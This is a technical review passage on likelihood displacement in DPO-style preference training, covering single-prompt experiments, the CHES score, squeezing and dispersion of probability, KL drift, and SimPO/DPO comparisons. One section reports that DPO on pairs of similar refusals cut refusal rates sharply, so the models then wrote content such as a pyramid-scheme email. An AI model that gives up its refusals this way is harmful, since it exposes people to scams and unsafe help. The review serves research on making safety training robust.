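### Experiments with a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested this on three small and mid-sized open models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first gave each model a short round of supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 updates on one prompt, with β at 0.1. They ran each setting up to ten times, using a different prompt each time, and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

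| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in preferred probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
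| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The most dramatic drop in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03 for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, is benign. The probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which are different tokens, but a user would hardly notice the change.

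The table also shows the largest fall between any two points in training, not the change from start to finish. For Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five updates, so it must have started below 0.5, climbed to 0.99 and then fallen sharply. The probability of "Sure" recovered from its fall and finished well above its starting value, so this isn't displacement, which is defined by comparing the model before and after training.

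In most of the catastrophic cases, the wrong answer gained probability only briefly. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose in all eight stable runs, by an average of 0.40 in the first five updates. By the 25th update, most of the probability had moved to other forms of "no". In Gemma-2B, the probability of words of agreement rose noticeably in only one of ten runs.

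Earlier papers attributed the drop in probability to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, responses with several tokens, and the initial supervised fine-tuning. The experiments show that none of these is necessary. The drop occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only one pair with one-token answers. It also occurred without supervised fine-tuning, when the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B.

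IPO, whose loss stops favoring a wider gap once the gap reaches a target, didn't prevent displacement either. With IPO, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. Most of the other drops were much smaller than with DPO, though the IPO runs also used a learning rate ten times lower.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding before each of its tokens. Razin and colleagues show that the change in the preferred response's log-probability then also depends on the inner products between these embeddings, both within the preferred response and between the two responses. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's token probabilities. On average, more than 69 percent of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting all of them to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity,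 or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\; \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here h_{w,k} is the hidden embedding just before the k-th token of the preferred response, and h_{l,k'} is the same for the dispreferred response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. A higher score predicts more displacement.

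If the preferred response's embeddings add up to (3, 1) and the dispreferred response's to (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If the dispreferred sum is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The formula matches the condition on gradients, with the sums of embeddings in place of g_w and g_l.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences. They took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each group. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly for all the models. The log-probability of preferred responses fell severely in the high-score groups and rose in the low-score groups. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

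Simpler measures of similarity predicted displacement poorly in the same test. Pal and colleagues had found in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other, can cause displacement. But when Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the average probability of the preferred responses rose in most groups and fell only slightly in a few. Grouping pairs by the similarity of their final hidden embeddings gave the same result. Shared wording is therefore not enough to cause displacement, which can also occur when responses have few words in common but the model represents them similarly.

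The averages mostly rose, which also suggests that displacement isn't inevitable on ordinary chat data. But each of these runs was short, with only 16 updates (512 pairs in batches of 32).

CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring pairs was two tutorials for the same hairstyle, and the dispreferred one was about twice as long. One of the lowest-scoring pairs paired a full recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply that contained no recipe. A second version of the score divides by the responses' lengths to remove this bias.

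*DPO-Shift* argues that both answers in a preference pair may be competent and similar in meaning, because datasets such as UltraFeedback collect several models' answers to the same prompt and use GPT-4 to choose between them.

### Effects of other pairs

When a model is trained on many prompts, a preference pair from one prompt can also lower the probability of the preferred response to another. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of one-token answers, this happens when the preferred answer to one prompt is the dispreferred answer to the other. It can also happen when the two pairs have no answers in common. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and another prompt trains the model to prefer "Sure" over "Maybe". If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, and its hidden embeddings for the two prompts are similar, training on the second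 pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that an update raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the share is smaller. For example, if a response wins 80 percent of its comparisons, the next update lowers its probability if the predicted share is 90 percent and raises it if the predicted share is 70 percent.

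Under this rule, a response that wins its only recorded comparison should always gain probability, because the predicted share never quite reaches 100 percent. Displacement contradicts this because the rule's formula includes only the response's own gradient and omits the effects of other responses. Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to those effects.

Kim and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments. After one update on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. The probabilities of most other responses barely changed, but one response that resembled the preferred one became noticeably more likely. After one update on a whole set of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one pair to also change the probabilities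 of responses in other pairs.

Training length may explain why this seems to conflict with the displacement that Razin and colleagues produced with a single pair. Kim and colleagues took one step, while Razin and colleagues took 100, and in several of the longer runs the preferred answer's probability rose before it fell. The gradient condition suggests why it later fell. As the probability approaches 1, the preferred answer's gradient g_w shrinks toward zero, and ‖g_w‖² shrinks faster than ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, so the inner product, if positive, eventually becomes the larger of the two.

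Preferred responses can also become less likely in larger runs. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO training in models that take images and text. The preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly, then declined steadily, with a marked fall after step 1,000. Because the reference model is frozen, a falling implicit reward means that the response's log-probability is falling too. Developers who stop training early may therefore see a smaller drop than those who train for longer.

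The fall may also be uneven within a response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of displacement comes from a few outlier tokens with very low probabilities. One token that drops from 0.5 to 0.0001 lowers a response's log-probability by 8.5. Spread over 200 tokens, the same fall would make each token only about 4 percent less likely. The model's behavior could be quite different in the two cases, since it would avoid one particular word or phrase in the first and become slightly less likely to choose each word in the second.

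### When displacement undoes safety training

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models that already refused most of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model picked the better response when both were of the same kind.

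After one pass of DPO over about 370 of these prompts, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training data was meant only to teach refusal, and none of it rewarded complying.

This happened because both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts, so DPO was often teaching the model to prefer one refusal over another. In one example, a prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses declined to write it and offered other help, in slightly different words. After training, the model wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of the dispreferred refusal had also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and compliance had become more likely.

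Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. Both kinds of pair tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies: adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, replacing the pairs with human-labeled responses from various other models, and keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

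| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| On human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| On the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering improved refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred responses lost much of their probability with filtering and became much more likely with the supervised term. Since the models refused more often after filtering, at least some of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals, so the displacement was largely benign. The log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor guide to whether training has gone wrong, and it matters more which responses gain probability.

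The comparison is limited because five percent of the data is only about 18 pairs, so one pass over them involves far fewer updates than one over all 370. Shorter training could explain why the filtered models avoided damage, but not why their refusal rates rose. When Razin and colleagues kept more than 15 percent of the pairs, refusal rates fell again.

They also chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times the rate in their main single-prompt DPO runs. A lower rate might well have done less harm. The result shows how badly training on similar pairs can go, but not how often ordinary safety training fails this way.

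DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign rather than catastrophic when a prompt has many good answers. Displacement does more harm in mathematics, because few responses are correct and almost any probability the preferred response loses goes to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues connect displacement with the weaker performance in mathematics and reasoning that several studies found after DPO.

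### Does on-policy data help?

The refusal experiment suggests that displacement is not weaker with on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model being trained or its recent starting point. Training on the original pairs, which were on-policy, produced severe displacement, while training on the human-labeled pairs, which came from other models, produced none. But this comparison doesn't isolate the source of the responses, because every human-labeled pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them used a learning rate five times lower. The contrast within each pair may have mattered more than where the responses came from.

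On-policy responses also lose log-probability for a mathematical reason. No other model can give a model's own samples a higher average log-probability than the model itself does, so any change to the policy lowers this average by the forward KL from the starting model to the new one. If the pairs are random samples from the starting model, the preferred responses can gain log-probability on average only if the dispreferred ones lose more. This applies to fresh samples, but training can still raise the probability of the particular responses it uses. Responses from other sources usually start with lower probabilities and have more room to rise.

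On-policy data can still improve the model. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, then replaced the preferred responses with the best of the model's own samples, as judged by a reward model. After two rounds, the new model won 58.6 percent of comparisons with a model trained on the original data. They measured rewards and win rates but not the probability of preferred responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether displacement weakened.

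### Displacement without a reference model

Dropping the reference model doesn't remove the cause of the fall in preferred responses' probability. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to SimPO and CPO, which don't use a reference model, though their experiments cover only DPO and IPO.

Because SimPO divides each response's gradient by the response's length, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

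$$\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{|y_w|} - \frac{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}{|y_l|}$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, ‖g_w‖² was 2 and the inner product was 3. Under SimPO, the preferred response still loses probability if both responses have the same length. If the dispreferred response is twice as long, its weight relative to the preferred response halves. The inner product term then falls to 1.5, which is less than 2, so the preferred response gains probability. SimPO should therefore cause less displacement than DPO on pairs with a longer dispreferred response, and more on pairs with a longer preferred response. Pairs with a longer dispreferred response are common among those with high CHES scores.

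In SimPO, larger values of the target margin γ tended to lower the average log-probability of preferred responses. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

The gradient weight, σ(γ − m), helps explain this. When the preferred response's reward is ahead by m = 2, a pair has a weight of 0.12 if γ is 0, but 0.40 if γ is 1.6, the best value for Mistral-Base. With a larger γ, training continues longer on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so any downward push on their preferred responses also lasts longer, though the direction of a single pair's update doesn't change. Çağatan and Akgün's small Pythia model fits this pattern, since its log-probabilities collapsed further at larger margins.

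CPO counters the decrease more strongly because its supervised term adds ‖g_w‖², which is never negative, to the change in the preferred log-probability. In the two-parameter example, with β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the preference part of the loss contributes −0.05 and the supervised term contributes +2, so the preferred response becomes more likely.

Razin and colleagues leave ORPO as an open question because its odds ratio doesn't fit their general loss. But ORPO can also lower the probability of preferred responses, as Hong and colleagues saw in a run with λ set to 1.0.

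## Where does the lost probability go, and how far do the models drift?

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must gain the probability they lose. This amount can be large for one-word answers, but longer responses have almost no probability to lose. For example, a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The model's behavior changes because training also changes the probabilities of the many responses that resemble the pair. Researchers disagree about which kinds of response gain probability.

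### The squeezing effect

The squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland's idea that lost probability gathers on whatever was already most likely, follows from the softmax function. Suppose training can adjust each response's score s separately, and it lowers the log-probability of the dispreferred response y_l with a step of size η. The scores change by

$$\Delta s_l = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta s_i = \eta\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq l)$$

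Every other score rises in proportion to that response's probability, so the likeliest response gains the most. To a first approximation, a response ends up more likely only if its own probability is above

$$\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_l$$

This threshold is high when the model assigns one response much more probability than the others and the dispreferred response is already rare. It is 0.41 in the table's invented example, where η is 1.

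| | Favorite | Preferred | Third | Fourth | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| After lowering the dispreferred response only | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After DPO's full update | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

When training only pushes the dispreferred response down, all the probability goes to the response that was already most likely, and even the preferred response becomes less likely. DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which lowers every other response's score by ηπ_i. For the three responses that are neither preferred nor dispreferred, this exactly cancels the effect of the downward push, so their scores don't change and the preferred response becomes more likely. Squeezing therefore can't explain the one-token cases in which the preferred response became less likely.

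Squeezing may still matter in longer responses, because the upward and downward pushes cancel only at the token where the two responses diverge. Each later token of the dispreferred response follows text that the preferred response doesn't contain, so only the downward push acts there, and the most likely continuation gains the most probability. Since all contexts share the same parameters, the change can spread to similar text.

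The threshold also suggests that squeezing should be mild when the model often produces the dispreferred response. If that response has a probability of 0.30 and the other three responses have 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the threshold is zero and all three gain probability. Pushing down a response the model would hardly ever write spreads the probability less widely.

### Dispersion onto unseen responses

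Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Properties* that the probability instead scatters at random over responses outside the training pairs. They start from the imbalance described earlier, where the less likely the dispreferred response becomes, the more its probability dominates the loss. In their view, training then does little except suppress the dispreferred response. Because the preferred response often shares tokens and patterns with the dispreferred one, its probability is likely to fall too.

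This argument overstates the imbalance. Training adjusts scores rather than probabilities, and a tiny probability barely moves when its score changes. The two effects cancel, and *3D-Properties* itself finds in its appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale. The remaining cause is the overlap between the responses, which Razin and colleagues analyze through hidden embeddings. *3D-Properties* extends the argument to SimPO, where the same objection applies.

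Yan and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the pairs. Each of the eight responses in the data started with a probability of 0.12. Yan and colleagues then trained the network with DPO for 500 epochs. The preferred responses became more likely at first and less likely later, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

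To imitate data from another model, they then lowered the starting probability of the preferred responses, the dispreferred ones or both from 0.12 to 0.02. The unseen responses gained the least probability in the original setting, where the preferred response peaked at about 0.6.

This pattern fits squeezing better than random scattering. In the original setting, the eight responses in the data start with 0.96 of the probability, leaving an average of 0.02 for each unseen response. If each response in one group starts at 0.02 instead, the unseen responses average 0.22, and if both groups start that low, they average 0.42. So in three of the four settings, the unseen responses started out the most likely. They gained least in the original setting, where they started out least likely, but any gain there is harder to explain by squeezing alone.

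A second toy experiment suggests a third possibility, that the outcome is partly arbitrary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) built a tree with three choices at each step, a small-scale model of writing a response token by token. They trained a small recurrent network on three example paths, then on one preference between two of them. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss is max(0, 1 − m) for margin m), each with three values of β. All three methods moved a good deal of probability to paths outside the data, where it was concentrated on a few paths. The share that went to unseen paths varied between repeated DPO runs. Many ways of distributing the remaining probability give an equally low loss, so small random differences in training can determine which one results.

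These accounts largely overlap. "Unseen" means absent from the training pairs, and a model's most likely answer to a prompt is usually absent from a public dataset, so a shift of probability to that answer usually counts as both squeezing and dispersion. The accounts disagree only about responses that were both unseen and unlikely. For those, Razin and colleagues' analysis adds a factor missing from the other two: a response can gain probability because its representation in the model lies in the direction of the update, as "Yes" did when training favored "No" over "Never".

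### Measurements on language models

There is less evidence from real models. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on math problems. The preferred solutions came from the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset, and the dispreferred ones from that same model or a weaker one, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the changes in average log-probability per token and in the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

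| Preferred / dispreferred from | 13B: preferred | 13B: dispreferred | 13B: full marks | 33B: preferred | 33B: dispreferred | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | +4.9 | −0.003 | −0.004 | +3.0 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.6 | +0.158 | −0.073 | −0.3 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | −3.9 | +0.002 | −0.313 | 0.0 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | −5.4 | +0.057 | −0.078 | +2.1 |

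The preferred responses lost probability only when both responses came from Baichuan, and these runs improved the models most. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the more probability the preferred responses gained, the worse the model performed. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement in the Baichuan runs to the slow decline in the probability of the dispreferred responses. This explanation is a poor fit for three of the four settings for the larger model, because its second-best result came with a decline of 0.078, slightly faster than the 0.073 in a setting where performance fell slightly.

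The small falls in the top row are unsurprising for the larger model, because a model's own samples can only lose log-probability on average when the model changes. The smaller model trained on the larger one's responses, so its data was only roughly on-policy. The paper doesn't report which other responses gained probability in either model, so its evidence for dispersion comes from the toy network.

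Cho and colleagues came closer to measuring the shift. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked log(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), the log of the total probability of the two responses in a pair. Under DPO this total declined gradually, and they conclude that probability moved to off-distribution responses. The decline shows that the pair became less likely, but not where the probability went, because two long responses hold so little of it. Cho and colleagues say only that the reduction likely extends to similar responses. They got more direct evidence from a toy network with four prompts and four responses to each, two of them unseen. DPO failed to keep the probability of some unseen responses low, most clearly for two of the prompts.

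The same Qwen runs show that a policy can drift from the reference without losing probability on the preferred responses. DPO with a supervised term pushed the probability of those responses toward 100 percent, but its KL divergence from the reference was large, as was plain DPO's. Two other variants stayed close to the reference. One adds a penalty when a preferred response falls below its reference probability, and the other limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by suppressing the dispreferred response. The result for DPO with a supervised term matters for ORPO and CPO, which also rely on such a term. However, the training setup was extreme, with 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and each method was run only once.

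### When the probability moves to a better response

Lost probability can also go to a response better than both of those in the pair. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each described by two features. The policy's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| True reward | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
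| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The paper prints the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make C the worst response. Its conclusion requires 1 and 10, as in the table.)

The training pairs compare only A and B, and people almost always prefer B. The policy can fit this only by shifting weight from the first feature to the second, which raises C's score relative to A's by twice as much as it raises B's. B's score always lies halfway between the other two, so, because the exponential function is convex, B's probability can never exceed its starting value of one third. The preferred response therefore has to lose probability, and it loses more as the policy fits the preferences better.

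The same thing happened in the 100-response simulation by Song and colleagues described earlier. As DPO made the unseen best response more likely, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward had the same effect, so a drop in the preferred responses' probability isn't in itself a fault of DPO.

The extrapolation works only if the compared responses together cover all the features that matter, as A and B do, and the true reward depends on those features in the same way beyond the data. Suppose A, B and C are summaries of 50, 100 and 150 words, and people prefer 100 words to 50 but would find 150 tedious. The training pairs are the same as before, so the policy is too, and at β = 1 it writes the 150-word summary 99 percent of the time.

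Length is one example of this risk. Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from their trained models and tested how well length alone predicted the implicit reward. Length predicted it much better for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and better when β kept the model closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference, extrapolates along the simplest feature.

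Without shared features, as in the other simulation, nothing guides the extrapolation. Language models share features extensively, but training can pick out the wrong ones, as when training on pairs of refusals taught models to comply.

### Quality rises and then falls as KL grows

Some drift may help and some may harm, so its overall effect has to be measured. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. They evaluated each model at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end. Each time, the model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

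For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The runs with the weakest constraint did best after only a quarter of the data. After that, their summaries got worse as KL kept growing. A developer who trains for the usual one full pass can therefore end up well past the peak win rate. Plots for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset show a similar trade-off.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings, and its quality declined almost at once. IPO usually ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β, as its fixed target for the margin would suggest. With 6.9 billion parameters, IPO's quality declined little or not at all. In every method, the final KL clearly depended on β, which gave rough control over it. The proof that DPO's KL can be unbounded describes a worst case that these runs didn't reach.

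The researchers fitted the curves with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had proposed for RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL, and constants a and b that depend on the model and data, quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about equally well, though, so the data support a hump without settling its exact shape.

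Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a discernible relationship with the win rate. Both could therefore improve steadily while the summaries got worse.

The study also plotted quality against the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability, and the win rate again rose and then fell as that loss grew. If the reference model has been fine-tuned on preferred responses, they should resemble its own samples, so their average log-probability should fall by roughly the forward KL whenever the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement. Song and colleagues object that reference models more often resemble the source of both responses in a pair, or of neither. The measured rise and fall in win rate doesn't depend on the forward-KL approximation, but the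 claim that a decline is necessary does. In three of the four Baichuan2 settings the preferred responses gained probability, and in two of those, one for each model size, the test score still rose.

How much drift is worthwhile should also depend on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study an idealized case in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average reward can improve by at most

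$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can't do better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The maximum of n normal draws grows only like the square root of 2 log n.

With 92,000 comparisons and p at its highest value of 1, the data term is about 12 nats, and any KL beyond that brings no further improvement. Song and colleagues measured 45 and 69 nats for DPO on Reddit summaries. The contrast is only suggestive, because real rewards aren't independent and a model can generalize from one response to another. The bound applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one trained directly on them. Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit the predicted growth well, but they used separate reward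 models and didn't test DPO or related methods.

### What SimPO's KL measurement covers

Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between SimPO models and their reference during training and called it "reasonably small". A higher β lowered the KL for both SimPO and DPO, and the effect was stronger for DPO at high values. With Mistral-Base, the model used in this setup, a lower β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the higher KL. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference may have little benefit. With the chat version of Llama-3-8B, a much stronger starting point, a β as high as 10 did better.

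But they took the measurement on preferred responses from a held-out part of the dataset, not on text the SimPO models wrote. This can miss most of the drift. Suppose the reference opens 5 percent of its responses with a certain phrase, and the trained policy opens 50 percent with it. After the phrase, the policy writes 100 tokens, each twice as likely under the policy as under the reference. All other text is unchanged.

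| Measurement | Result in nats |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL, on the policy's own samples | 35.5 |
| Log of policy over reference probability, on a preferred response without the phrase | −0.64 |
| KL between the two models' next-token distributions, summed along that preferred response | 0.83 |

The choice of opening contributes 0.83 nats to the reverse KL. The 100 tokens after the phrase contribute 100 × log 2, or 69.3 nats, in half of the samples, which adds 34.7 nats on average. A preferred response without the phrase can be used to measure only the change in how responses open, however much the text after the phrase changes.

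A reverse KL penalty guards against new behaviors of this kind, and training without a reference leaves them unchecked. For example, models trained with SimPO without length normalization generated repetitive passages. The measurement by Meng and colleagues is good evidence that full SimPO doesn't greatly change the probability of good held-out answers, but it doesn't show how far the models' own output has drifted.

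A direct test would take little compute, since it needs only samples from the trained policy and one pass of the saved SFT model over each of them. The result would be harder to interpret when ORPO starts from a base model, because there is no SFT model to compare with, and distance from the base model mixes unwanted drift with the change from continuing text to answering requests. The log-probability curves that Hong and colleagues report for ORPO track only preferred and dispreferred responses from the dataset, so, like SimPO's KL, they don't measure how much probability moves to other responses.

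## Which does better in controlled comparisons, with or without a reference?

The main argument against the reference model is that DPO's loss can be low even when the policy still favors the worse response. This happens when the policy favors that response less strongly than the reference does.

Meng and colleagues found that, among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one. SimPO can't have this mismatch, because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant. SimPO's reward also agreed with the preference labels more often than DPO's did on held-out pairs.

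These measurements use existing responses. To find out whether the mismatch makes a model worse, researchers have to compare responses that trained models write.

### SimPO against DPO and ORPO

Meng and colleagues compared the methods in four settings. Two are the Mistral settings described earlier, and the other two follow the same plan with Llama-3-8B. The Base settings use UltraFeedback's responses, and the Instruct settings use the starting model's own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions, and a language model judges the answers without correcting for length.

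| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2: before training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| Arena-Hard: before training | 1.3 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 22.3 |
| ORPO | 7.0 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 33.8 |

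SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points, several times the standard deviation of about one point. But ORPO and CPO, which also have no reference model, scored below DPO in all four settings. This suggests that SimPO's gain came from something other than removing the reference model.

SimPO also has length normalization and a target margin, so its lead over DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Meng and colleagues make a partial separation possible, because they also tried DPO with length normalization. The table sets the AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO beside the earlier ones for SimPO without each of its additions:

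| | Mistral-Base, with reference | Mistral-Base, without | Mistral-Instruct, with reference | Mistral-Instruct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 15.1 | 11.9 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Average log-probability | 21.0 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 30.9 |

The bottom row is the closest to a controlled test, because neither loss has a target margin and they differ only in the reference. Using the reference raised the score by 4.2 points in one setting and lowered it by 9.2 in the other. In the top row, the loss with a reference did better in both settings, even though the loss without one had SimPO's target margin. SimPO's advantage therefore comes from a combination of changes, and on Mistral-Base, length normalization alone brought DPO within half a point of full SimPO.

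Meng and colleagues explain that the data for Mistral-Base has a strong length bias, while the preferred and dispreferred responses for Mistral-Instruct have similar lengths. This accounts for why length normalization helped DPO on Mistral-Base, but not for why it lowered DPO's score by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct.

### How β changes the result

Liu and colleagues argue that some comparisons underrate DPO because they use too large a β. They trained two models on UltraFeedback for up to three passes: a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on conversations, and Tulu-2-7B, an open chat model built on Llama 2. For each, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

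| β | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu-2-7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

Both models did best with a β well below the common setting of 0.1, but the safe range was narrow. Tulu-2-7B peaked at 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.005. The gains are modest relative to the noise in this benchmark, especially for Tulu-2-7B, but the collapse is clearly larger than the noise.

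The ranking results in the table weaken the mismatch argument. Lowering β repairs the mismatch, but of the DPO models in the table, those that ranked the most pairs correctly wrote the worst responses. Setting the target margin too high in SimPO has a similar effect. A policy can learn to rank two given texts correctly without becoming likely to write anything as good as the better one.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the instability in individual tokens. At small β, a few tokens changed enormously in probability while most changed little. Among frequent tokens, the token that ends a response fell most in probability, and it fell further at smaller β, so the models wrote longer responses. An average log-probability difference of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, but a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent such a change in one token.

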